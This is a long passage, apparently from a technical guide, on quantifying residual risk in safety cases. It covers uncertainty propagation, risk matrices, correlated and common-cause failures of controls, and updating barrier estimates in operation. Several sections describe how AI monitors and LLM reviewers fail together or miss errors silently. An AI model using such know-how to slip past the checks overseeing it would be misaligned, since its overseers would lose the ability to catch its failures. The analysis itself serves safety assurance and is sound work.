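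With such a wide range, it matters whether the 99 percent is a median or a mean. Suppose the median miss probability is 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.1 to 10 percent, and the distribution is lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten. The mean miss probability is then about 2.6 percent, because the high values raise the average much more than the low values reduce it. The rover's mean residual frequency would be 2.6 per 1,000 hours, which is above the tolerance even though the engineer's median estimate was 99 percent.

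### Running the whole bow-tie many times

A short formula is enough when only one quantity is uncertain. A real bow-tie may have dozens of uncertain threats and barriers, and analysts usually handle these with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly chosen inputs:

1. Write the residual risk as a formula, using the rules for paths and for the points where they meet.
2. Give each uncertain input a distribution, including the frequencies of the threats.
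3. Draw one random value for each input. If the same control appears on several paths, use the same value on all of them.
4. Calculate the residual risk from those values and record it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least several thousand times.
6. Report the mean, the 95th percentile and the share of results above the tolerance.

Three invented draws for the rover might look like this:

| Draw | Out-of-range values | Threshold check misses | Plausible wrong values | Movement check misses | Values that reach the filter |
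|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.4% | 55 | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 58 | 2.3% | 41 | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.7% | 62 | 3.4% | 2.5 |

The third draw exceeds the tolerance of 2. If 900 of 10,000 draws did, the estimated chance of exceeding the tolerance would be 9 percent, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. More draws would narrow that margin, but only more evidence about the sensor and the checks would reduce the uncertainty about the rover.

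An analyst can also use the simulation to decide which evidence to collect, by fixing one input at a time and seeing how much the range of results shrinks. For example, the figure of 50 wrong values per 1,000 hours might come from a count of five in 100 hours, which is compatible with a long-run frequency from about 16 to 117 per 1,000 hours. If the team already has Beta(990, 10) for the checks, the sensor's failure rate is the larger source of uncertainty, and recording more hours of driving would help more than testing the checks again.

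*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists Monte Carlo evaluation as one kind of evidence that can show whether a system meets a risk threshold. It calls for transparent assumptions, calibration against real data and an analysis of the result's sensitivity to each parameter. However, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), existing approaches to catastrophic AI risk typically discuss uncertainty in words or explore several scenarios, without modelling it as explicit probabilities.

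*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) applies a Monte Carlo simulation to two AI agents. In the first case, a warehouse robot receives corrupted sensor data, its computer responds late and the robot moves unsafely. In the second, a corrupted record or prompt reaches an agent that processes bank loan documents, and a delayed review lets the error spread to the rest of the workflow.

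For each path, the method multiplies five factors: the frequency of the threat, how reachable the system is, how easily the threat can exploit it, the severity of the outcome and how far the damage spreads. It then divides by *K*, which measures the effectiveness of the controls:

*K* = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability with them

*K* is a risk reduction factor. The controls here are much weaker than one with 99 percent integrity. For the robot, *K* is 1.527, so the controls prevent about 35 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur within the simulated 0.75-second period. For the banking agent, *K* is 1.339, so the controls prevent about 25 percent of catastrophes.

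| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score from single values | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Mean of 5,000 simulated runs | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| 95th percentile of the runs | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The single-value scores are within about 1 percent of the simulated means, but an analyst who calculated only those scores would not know that one run in 20 gave a score about two and a half times as high as the mean.

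The scores are not in units of money or injury, and Karim and colleagues say that readers should use them only for comparison. That comparison depends mostly on two assigned inputs, severity and the factor for spreading damage. The product of these two inputs is 2.64 times as high for the robot as for the banking agent, and the robot's overall score is 2.65 times as high, so the other factors almost cancel out. The model treats the five factors as independent, so if severe failures tend to spread further, the true range could be wider than the simulated one.

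### When nobody can justify a distribution

Sometimes a team knows only the lowest, highest and average values that an input has taken elsewhere. Probability bounds analysis calculates the range of results that any distribution with those three values could produce. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically.

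Such a pipeline has an AI detector that looks for vulnerable code, a second tool that repairs what the detector finds, and another round of detection to check the repairs. A flaw disappears only if the detector finds it and the repair works, so the successes multiply:

share of flaws fixed = detector's catch rate × repair tool's success rate

The case study concerns AIBugHunter, a pipeline whose developers had evaluated its two parts separately. Its detector had a published catch rate of 86 percent, and its repair tool had a success rate of 44 percent. At these rates, the detector would find 756 of 879 vulnerable code samples, and the tool would repair 333 of those. That is 38 percent of the total, so quoting the repair tool's 44 percent for the whole pipeline would already be too optimistic.

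The researchers then tested how uncertainty about the detector's true catch rate would affect the share of flaws fixed. They collected 2,328 catch rates from 115 publications on AI vulnerability detection, ranging from 0.07 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.74. When they simulated the pipeline with this range, the share of flaws fixed ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. The upper end should be 0.44, because even a perfect detector cannot make the repair tool more successful. The extra 0.03 is probably random variation in the simulation.

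The low end, 0.07 × 0.44, is possible but easy to misread, because it pairs this repair tool with the worst detector in the collection. With a mean catch rate of 0.74, the expected share of flaws fixed is 0.74 × 0.44, or 33 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. The mean also limits the worst case to at most 28 percent of cases. If more had a catch rate of 0.07, even perfect detection in the rest could not bring the average up to 0.74.

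Whether 0.03 is a reasonable warning depends on what the user knows. An organisation that has measured a catch rate of 0.86 on code like its own has little reason to worry about a rate as low as 0.07. One that plans to use the detector on unfamiliar code has more reason to worry, because published results vary so much. However, the range is too narrow in one respect, because Mezzi and colleagues treat the repair tool's 0.44 as exact and assume that the tool never damages good code.

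### Comparing the result with a tolerance

Many tools carry only single values through the calculation. In their taxiing aircraft example, Denney and Pai describe a barrier that should disconnect the AI system estimating the aircraft's position when that system becomes unreliable. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, which they represent as Beta(24, 8), with a mean integrity of 75 percent. Their version of AdvoCATE used only the mean to calculate risk, and they planned to add the uncertainty later. The barrier's mean miss probability is 25 percent, but its 95 percent upper bound is about 38 percent. The risk along the barrier's path could therefore be about 50 percent higher than the calculated result, which doesn't include this uncertainty.

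Using only means can also give the wrong average risk. Suppose that the rover's filter can recover from one wrong value but not from two in a row, and that misses are independent once the check's integrity is known. If *m* is the miss probability, the check misses two consecutive wrong values with probability *m*². If *m* is known to be 1 percent, that is 1 in 10,000. Under Beta(99, 1), the average of *m*² is almost 2 in 10,000, because the possibility of a worse check raises the average more than the possibility of a better one lowers it. Under Beta(990, 10), the average is only 10 percent above 1 in 10,000.

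Even with the full distribution, someone has to choose which number to compare with the tolerance. The argument for the mean is that it gives the probability of harm directly. Under either beta distribution, the chance that a check misses the next wrong value is 1 percent. A target level of safety is a probability per unit of operation, so the mean is the natural figure to compare with it. If a company runs many unrelated systems, its total losses also depend mainly on the means for those systems.

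The argument for an upper bound is that the uncertainty does not average out within one system. Every rover in a fleet runs the same software, so if the movement check misses 3 percent of wrong values, it does so on all of them. With an upper bound, a team also gains by collecting more evidence. In the rover example, going from Beta(99, 1) to Beta(990, 10) leaves the mean at 1.0 but lowers the bound from 3.0 to 1.6, which brings it within the tolerance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also favours an upper bound. Under its proposed method for testing AI systems for driverless trains, a system passes only if its measured failure rate is below the limit by more than the margin of error.

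The choice of confidence level for an upper bound is partly arbitrary, and moving from 95 to 99 percent would raise the rover's bound from 3.0 to 4.5. Bounds also become far too cautious if an analyst applies them to each input separately. For five barriers on a path, each with an independent Beta(99, 1), multiplying the upper bounds gives a risk more than 200 times the mean, and the chance that the true risk is that high is below half a percent. The analyst should carry the whole distributions through the calculation and take the bound only at the end.

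A sensible rule is to compare the mean risk with the tolerance and also limit the chance that the risk exceeds it, for instance to 5 percent. The rover passes both tests with Beta(990, 10) but fails the second with Beta(99, 1). The team should set both limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever test the system passes.

Neither figure shows who bears the risk. In the railway paper's example, a system must miss no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk and 200 times the risk faced by people with light skin. Testing the whole population more would make the average more precise but would not remove this difference. The paper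 therefore requires the system to meet the limit for each group separately.

### What a risk matrix leaves out

In aviation, the calculated probability often goes into a risk matrix, a grid of probability categories against severity categories. Denney and Pai's example has five probability categories, from frequent to extremely improbable, and five severity categories, from minimal to catastrophic. Each cell has a risk level, such as low or medium. The matrix helps managers compare very different hazards, but it discards most of the detail in the calculation.

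The taxiing example shows how a risk matrix can hide large changes in risk. At first, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway is about 1.6 in 100,000, and the risk falls in the matrix's low category. Then obscured runway markings become a third more common, and the barrier that disconnects the AI system misses about 29 percent of demands instead of 25 percent. The probability rises by 49 percent, to about 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the same cell. The category changes only when emergency braking also becomes less reliable and the probability reaches 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times its original level.

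A risk in the "low" category can also exceed the target. Denney and Pai assume that the original risk meets the target level of safety. They also give an illustrative target of one such accident per million taxi operations, and suppose that a tenth of operations take place in the example's conditions. Even if no aircraft left the runway in other conditions, that target would allow only one accident per 100,000 operations in these. The original risk of 1.6 per 100,000, which is rated "low", would be 60 percent too high.

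Similar problems arise when people do arithmetic with the categories. The first version of SORA, an international method for assessing drone flights, gave each operation a ground risk class from 1 to 10 and subtracted points for protective measures. An operation in class 7 with measures worth 2 points and 1 point ended in class 4. Denney and colleagues object that the classes rank risks but do not measure the distance between them. Subtracting points would be valid if every class covered the same factor of risk, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, but the guidance had not established that the classes did so. In their example, two operations in the same class differ in risk by nearly a factor of ten.

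The opposite error occurs near a category boundary. Suppose a matrix puts the boundary at one wrong value per 1,000 hours, exactly where the rover's mean lies. A tiny revision to the catch rate would move the rover into another category, although its risk had hardly changed. If the team used the full distribution for the catch rate, Beta(99, 1), it could instead report a 63 percent chance that the rover belongs in the lower category and a 37 percent chance that it belongs in a higher one.

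## When can the figures for several controls be multiplied?

Suppose two controls guard against the same failure and each misses 1 percent of the time. If their misses were independent, so that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more likely, they would miss together on 1 in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). Real controls are seldom independent, and even a small dependence can make them miss together ten times as often. The rover's two position checks differ from this example because each guards against a different kind of wrong value.

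One form of multiplication is always valid. For controls A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

It is a mistake to multiply control A's miss probability by control B's general miss probability when B may do much worse on the failures that A misses.

BenchRisk, a scoring system for tests of language models, multiplies general figures. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which such tests can mislead their users, and 196 mitigations. Each mitigation removes a fixed fraction, set by expert judgement, of the remaining likelihood, so two that each halve it leave a quarter of the original. If both depend on keeping the test questions secret, a leak would defeat both, so the likelihood left could be closer to a half than a quarter. That could change a ranking, because a rival test with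 one mitigation worth 70 percent keeps 30 percent of the likelihood, which is worse than a quarter but better than a half.

In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the protection systems at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) warns against multiplying the figures for several barriers unless they fail independently under the conditions in question, and calls independence a strong assumption. Two barriers may share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure. At the collider, several kinds of instrument monitor the beam for developing faults, but they may all rely on the same equipment to dump it.

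### What a small correlation does

Correlation measures how far the misses of two controls coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the controls always miss together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for pairs of AI models that applies equally to other controls:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

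*m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss probabilities, and ρ is the correlation. For two controls that each miss 1 percent of demands, the square root is 0.0099. A correlation of 0.1 therefore adds 0.00099 to the product of 0.0001, so both controls miss together on about 1.09 in 1,000 demands, eleven times the product.

| Correlation | Demands that both miss, in 10,000 | B's miss probability once A has missed |
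|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 10.9% |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 30.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.1, B catches 99 percent of all failures but only 89 percent of those that A misses. The pair still misses about a ninth as many failures as A alone. A cheaper control that missed 10 percent of failures, independently of A, would do slightly better in B's place, since the pair would then miss 1 in 1,000.

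A team that knows nothing about the dependence can be sure only that the pair misses no more often than its better member, which here is 1 time in 100. Dependence matters much less where every step has to work, as when the rover's software must flag a wrong value and then leave it out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives bounds for that case. If two steps each work 99 percent of the time, both will work on 98 to 99 percent of demands, whatever the dependence. Multiplying gives 98.01 percent, which is near the low end. Positive correlation makes such a chain work slightly more often than the product implies, but it makes a pair of backups fail much more often.

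### Failures that are hard for every control

Two controls can be correlated even if separate teams built them and they share no parts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Every demand has a difficulty, which is the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team will fail on it. On any one demand, the programs of two separate teams fail independently. Over a mixture of demands they do not, because a failure by one program suggests that the demand is hard, and the other program is then more likely to fail too. The model gives:

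P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Multiplying the controls' failure rates gives the correct result only if every demand is equally hard. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58 percent of demands on average, and both programs in a pair fail on the same demand 0.37 percent of the time on average. That is 110 times the 0.0034 percent that multiplication would give.

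Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, so what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. The table pairs the control from the earlier example, which stops 99.9 percent of easy failures and 90 percent of hard ones, with each of two other controls. Within each row, the misses are independent.

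| Kind of failure | Share of demands | A misses | Similar partner misses | Contrasting partner misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for A | 10 in 11 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| Hard for A | 1 in 11 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| All failures | | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Demands that A and the partner both miss, in 10,000 | | | 9.1 | 0.19 |

All three controls have an integrity of 99 percent, but the contrasting partner leaves about one-fiftieth as many joint misses as the similar one. That is even fewer than the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify claiming a negative covariance for a real system, because estimating it would require many programs built by each method.

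Experiments with software support the pessimistic version of the model. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of a missile-launch program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

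Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Taking a vote among three of the agents' programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Knight and Leveson's groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. An average gain is a good reason to add a second control, but it does not establish how reliable a particular pair will be.

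### Faults that disable both controls

In a common-cause failure, one event puts both controls out of action, however easy the demand. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of debris from a burst engine that damages several parts of an aircraft at once. Sakharov writes the combined probability as:

P(both miss) = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁*q*₂

Here *q*cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both controls, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their miss probabilities when it does not. Suppose two beam monitors each miss 1 percent of faults, and the shared equipment that dumps the beam fails once in 1,000 demands. The protection fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, and the shared equipment causes ten of every eleven failures.

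More monitors could never bring that figure below 1 in 1,000. Extra controls help more when the problem is difficult demands. In the two-class example, a third control like A would reduce the joint misses from 9.1 to 0.9 in 10,000, because it would still stop 90 percent of the hard failures.

Engineers often estimate common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each control's failures that come from a common cause. For two controls with the same miss probability *m*:

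P(both miss) ≈ β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)²

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimates β for digital control equipment in nuclear plants as 0.045 for a group of hardware components and 0.429 for their software. Two controls that each miss 1 percent of demands would both miss about 5 in 10,000 with the hardware value and about 43 in 10,000 with the software value. The estimates are structured judgements, not counts of failures, because they come from scoring the equipment on eight factors, including separation, testing and safety culture. Redundancy and diversity account for more than half of the total software score, which is plausible because identical programs contain identical bugs.

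A single value of β may also be too crude. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) allows separate values for failures that continuous diagnostics detect, those that periodic tests detect, and those that only a real demand reveals. Common-cause failures in the last group are the most worrying because maintenance staff cannot repair them before the demand occurs.

AI reviewers can also share a fault. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes simulations in which three reviewers judge unsafe tasks, and the group fails if at least two reviewers fail. The group failed on no more than 1.3 percent of tasks without a shared fault, and on 82 to 99.6 percent with one, such as a fault in a tool or in the information they retrieved. The simulations imposed the shared fault every time, so these rates do not measure how often one would occur in practice.

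The reviewers' errors were nevertheless almost independent while the retrieval fault was present. Two of the reviewers each failed on 87.3 percent of tasks, and both failed on 76.2 percent, which is the product of their individual failure rates. A team that tested its reviewers under a single set of conditions could therefore find no correlation and still have reviewers that fail together when conditions change.

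### Doubt that the controls share

Multiplication can also fail because the team is unsure how good its controls are. The arithmetic is the same as for the single check that faced two wrong values in a row. Two controls of the same new design share one unknown miss probability, *m*, and their misses are independent once *m* is fixed. If the team describes *m* as Beta(1, 99), the counterpart of Beta(99, 1) for the integrity, the average probability that both miss is:

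E[*m*²] = (1 × 2) ÷ (100 × 101) = 0.000198

That is 1.98 in 10,000, about twice the product of the means. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.01, and it grows quickly with the number of controls. Four controls would all miss 2.3 demands in 10 million on average, 23 times the product of the means, 1 in 100 million.

Testing reduces this kind of dependence, but it does not make hard demands easier or separate two controls that share a power supply. If the controls have different designs and the team's doubts about them are unrelated, those doubts do not make it wrong to multiply the means.

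### Four layers on a gas separator

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, calculates the risk of one accident by two methods and gets very different answers. The plant separates gas from liquid, and excess pressure could cause an explosion. Four layers of protection are meant to prevent this: the ordinary control system, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic shutdown system and a manual shutdown. Wen counts both automatic systems as AI, a much broader use of the term than usual.

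For the layer of protection analysis, Wen uses generic miss probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, whose product is 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 accidents per million deviations. The other method, a Bayesian network, links the failures of machines and people to underlying causes such as faulty sensors, noise and fatigue. It gives 7.6 accidents per million deviations with the most favourable inputs and 110 with the least favourable, which are 76 and 1,100 times the first estimate.

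Wen publishes the network's probability for each outcome, from safe operation to an accident. Treating the outcomes as stages in one sequence gives an implied miss probability for each layer once all the earlier ones have failed:

| Layer | Layer of protection analysis | Network, best case | Network, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 10% | 21% | 14% |
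| Automatic shutdown | 1% | 47% | 25% |
| Manual shutdown | 1% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Accidents per million deviations | 0.1 | 7.6 | 110 |

The largest difference is in the automatic shutdown. Some of it comes from the different data the two methods start from, rather than from dependence. The network assumes a failure probability of 10.5 to 21.5 percent for sensors and for the valves and other devices that act on the plant. An earlier fault-tree study of the same plant, which left people out, put the probability that both automatic systems fail at 8 in 10,000, whereas the generic values imply 1 in 10,000. Substituting the study's figure alone would raise the layered result from 0.1 to 0.8 accidents per million, with every layer still treated as independent.

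Some dependence is still likely. The operator acts only after the control system has failed, and may have to rely on that system's readings. Fatigue or heat that slows the response to the alarm can also slow the manual shutdown. If one crew performs both human tasks, the rule against crediting a work group twice allows credit for only one of them. Dropping even the weaker credit raises the product to 1 in a million.

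There is reason to distrust the table's details, because the automatic shutdown appears less reliable in the best case than in the worst, although none of the published inputs is better in the worst case. Wen acknowledges that some inputs are expert judgements and recommends using such ranges only for comparisons. To isolate the effect of dependence, an analyst could multiply the four layers' overall miss probabilities from the network and compare the product with the network's accident probability.

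### Checks that depend on what they check

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the AI system it checks. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a self-driving car with a safety program that checks planned movements against the main system's model of the road. If the main system has not detected a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the model, and the safety program cannot flag a movement that would hit them. The program's probability of missing that failure is 100 percent, however well it catches others.

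Giving the monitor its own perception system would help, but if both systems learned from the same data, a situation missing from that data could make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in which a car driven by a person threw a pedestrian under a self-driving car, and ask whether any training set would have included that. They call it naive to multiply two failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million. They see no feasible way to validate independence at that level.

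Choosing a monitor from another developer may not be enough either, because the monitor could still make the same mistake as the model it checks and so approve a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different developers.

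Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models to measure the effect of diversity when two models judge the same claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal signals. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

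These models each made many errors, so they would often have been wrong together even if their errors were uncorrelated. Correlation matters far more for two controls that each miss 1 percent. If the same correlations applied, switching one control to a different model family would reduce joint misses from 37 to 27 in 10,000. That would be worthwhile, but the joint miss rate would still be 27 times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

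People who review a machine's output while relying on it have a similar problem. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists were wrong 18 percent of the time when the AI suggestion was right and 54 percent when it was wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI system is wrong in 5 percent of cases. The AI and the radiologist would then both be wrong in 2.7 percent of cases, which is 5 percent multiplied by 54 percent. Multiplying by 18 percent instead would give 0.9 percent, which is too low. Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the machine's should be closer to independent.

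### How to earn part of the credit

A second control still deserves some credit. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a backup program masked about 70 percent of the main program's failures. That is far from 99 percent, but it cuts the number of failures by more than a factor of three. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering diverse AI systems the way nuclear plants layer their protection systems. The main safety claim rests on the last layer, a conventional shutdown system that engineers can fully analyse, and the middle layers reduce the demands on it.

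Separation and diversity are reasons to expect low correlation between failures. Different sensors, power supplies and maintenance crews remove particular common causes, and different detection methods may have trouble detecting different failures. Sakharov cautions that neither redundancy nor diversity guarantees independence, so a team should trace each control from sensor to final action and look for anything shared. Tests should cover the same path, because testing two beam monitors separately would not reveal a fault in the equipment that dumps the beam.

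The most direct statistical test is to give control B the failures that control A has missed. If A's miss probability is known to be 1 percent, the number of failures that B stops in a row determines the credit at 95 percent confidence:

| A's misses that B has stopped, without exception | Demands needed to produce them | Miss probability to use for B | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None tested | 0 | 100% | 1 in 100 |
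| 29 | About 2,900 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299 | About 30,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

Testing the pair as a single control takes about as many demands as testing B on A's misses, so treating them as two controls saves no testing. Engineers can collect A's misses faster by generating unusually difficult failures, but the mix of failures may then differ from the mix in use. For many projects, 10 percent is a realistic aim for B.

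Counting joint misses also tests for dependence. In 30,000 demands, two independent controls that each miss 1 percent would both miss about three, whereas a correlation of 0.1 would produce about 33 joint misses. Even without joint data, a team can multiply the controls' miss rates within each class of failure and average the products, weighted by how common each class is. Littlewood and colleagues treat this average as the lowest joint miss rate the team may claim, because controls usually remain positively correlated within a class. For A and its similar partner, the limit is 9.1 in 10,000, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 would fail.

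In operation, a team often has no correct answers to compare the models' answers with. Gorbett and colleagues find shared errors without them by giving two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it cannot distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one. A count of zero is therefore not evidence of independence.

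Summary measures can make a pair of controls look better than it is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that a group of programs achieves. For two controls that each miss 1 percent of cases, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, the measure is 90 percent. Under independence, adding the second control would reduce the misses from 100 to 1 in 10,000. With the correlation, 10.9 misses remain, which is still about eleven times the figure obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

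## How is the figure revised once the system is in use?

Every demand in operation is another trial of the control, so a team can add the new successes and failures to those from testing and recalculate the integrity. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to find out how many demands and failures there were, as Denney and Pai's example of a taxiing aircraft shows.

### Updating a barrier on the taxiing aircraft

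The perception failover barrier disconnects the aircraft's neural network when the network's position estimates become unreliable. Denney and Pai's illustrative starting estimate of the barrier's integrity is 75 percent, based on 24 successes in 32 flight tests.

Once the aircraft is in service, its operators want to get more traffic through the runway. They let the aircraft stray further before the barrier disconnects the network. Over the next 10 taxi operations in the same conditions, the barrier fails four times. Denney and Pai count the other six operations as successes:

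revised integrity = (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71.4 percent

This is the mean of Beta(30, 12).

The failures also raise the estimate of how often the barrier is needed. The barrier acts when the runway's centreline markings are obscured, so Denney and Pai infer that this happened on four of the 10 operations. Their estimate rises from the equivalent of 10 occasions in 200 operations, or 5 percent, to 14 in 210, or 6.7 percent.

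With both changes in the bow-tie, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. Dividing the new probability by the approved baseline gives a risk ratio of 1.49. A ratio above 1 means the risk has gone up, even if it stays in the same category of the risk matrix, as it does here. The ratio also depends less on the absolute numbers, since it does not change if the model understates both probabilities by the same factor.

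The operators then allow the aircraft to stray further from the centreline before emergency braking starts. This lowers the integrity of the braking to about 96 percent and raises the probability of an overrun to the 2.4 in 10,000 mentioned earlier. These figures imply that the integrity was about 99.6 percent before the change, so a drop of less than four percentage points multiplied the braking's misses by ten.

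### Ten operations or four demands?

The calculation counts the same 10 operations in two incompatible ways. It first treats all 10 as trials of the barrier, then assumes that the markings were obscured in only four of them. On that assumption, the barrier faced four demands and failed every one. The other six operations were not successes, because the barrier was not needed. Counting only demands gives 24 successes and 12 failures, or an integrity of 66.7 percent.

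The barrier might instead have met six of 10 demands. In that case, 71.4 percent is right, but the markings must have been obscured 10 times, bringing the total to 20 times in 210 operations.

| Way of counting | Markings obscured | Barrier misses | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denney and Pai's | 6.7% | 28.6% | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Four demands, all failed | 6.7% | 33.3% | about 2.8 | about 1.7 |
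| Ten demands, four failed | 9.5% | 28.6% | about 3.4 | about 2.1 |

The last two rows are approximate because they scale only the affected path of the bow-tie. Both consistent counts give a higher risk than the published figure.

The choice of denominator also affects whether anyone would suspect that the barrier had changed, as it had here. If its integrity were still 75 percent, the barrier would fail at least four of 10 demands 22 percent of the time, which would be unremarkable, but it would fail four out of four only 0.4 percent of the time. Denney and Pai rightly insist that the definition of a failure stay the same after operators relax a control, so a disconnection that comes later than the original design allowed still counts as a failure.

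With more operations, the error can make a useless barrier look excellent. Suppose the markings are obscured in 5 percent of 1,000 operations and the barrier fails all 50 times. Subtracting the failures from the operations gives 950 "successes" and raises the estimate from 75 to 94 percent. Counting only the 50 demands lowers it to 29 percent.

Demands can be difficult to count, however. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, discusses the problem in a 2008 guideline for safety systems in the process industry. Keeping track of every activation of a large population of valves or detectors is often impractical, so the guideline compares failures with time in service instead. For 500 smoke detectors with an assumed rate of one hidden dangerous failure per million hours each, the expected number in a year is:

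500 × 8,760 × 0.000001 = about 4

A site that finds more than four should look for the cause. This method works for hardware that fails silently over time, provided staff test each detector, or a real demand activates it, at least once in the period. It works less well for the rover's position checks, because their misses depend on which bad readings they receive.

### Misses that nobody sees

A control usually leaves a record when it catches a failure, but often leaves none when it misses one, because it did not recognise that anything was wrong. Denney and Pai count successes by subtracting recorded failures from operations, so each unrecorded miss counts as a success. The rover's ground display has the same weakness, since Sljivo and colleagues count only the position errors that the software has detected.

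Suppose 1,000 bad readings reach a rover's check and the team eventually notices one in five of the misses:

| True integrity | Caught | Missed | Misses noticed | Integrity calculated from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 10 | 99.0% |

A control whose detection rate had fallen to 95 percent would still appear to meet its original estimate. More operating time would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. To correct it, the team needs information about misses from a source other than the control.

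The most direct source is an independent reference. For the rover, a ceiling camera could record the true position for comparison with every reading the check accepted. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a monitor that counts the traffic cones a car's camera system fails to detect. The monitor can do this because the car is in a simulator, which records where every cone is. On a real road, the developers would need a survey of the site or another sensor.

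A reference can miss some bad readings, as long as the ones it finds are a fair sample. The control in the earlier example has an integrity of 99 percent because it misses about one of 1,000 easy failures and ten of 100 hard ones. If the reference finds all the easy failures but only half of the hard ones, it will reveal about six misses in 1,050, and the control will appear to have an integrity of 99.4 percent.

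Engineers can also inject known faults into the running system and measure the fraction the control stops, since they know exactly how many they injected. Process plants similarly test their shutdown systems on a schedule. SINTEF points out that such a test can never fully reproduce a real demand, because releasing gas or starting a fire would itself be dangerous. Staff may also introduce new faults during the test, for instance by restoring the equipment incorrectly. On a rover, the team would have to keep the injected values away from the motors, and would learn only about the kinds of error it had thought to inject.

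Some misses are discovered because they cause harm. This evidence is hard to dispute, but it arrives late and there is little of it. In the earlier invented rover example, one in 50 wrong values that reached the filter led to a collision, so after 10 misses a team would still have an 82 percent chance of having seen no collision. When a collision happens, investigators should search the logs for similar readings that the check accepted without consequence, as there may be dozens.

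The remaining option is for people to review a sample of what the control accepted. If a million accepted readings include 10 bad ones, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Reviewers will find more by focusing on suspicious readings, such as those just inside the speed limit, but they then have to allow for how they chose the sample. They also have to check some ordinary readings, or they will learn nothing about errors that look ordinary.

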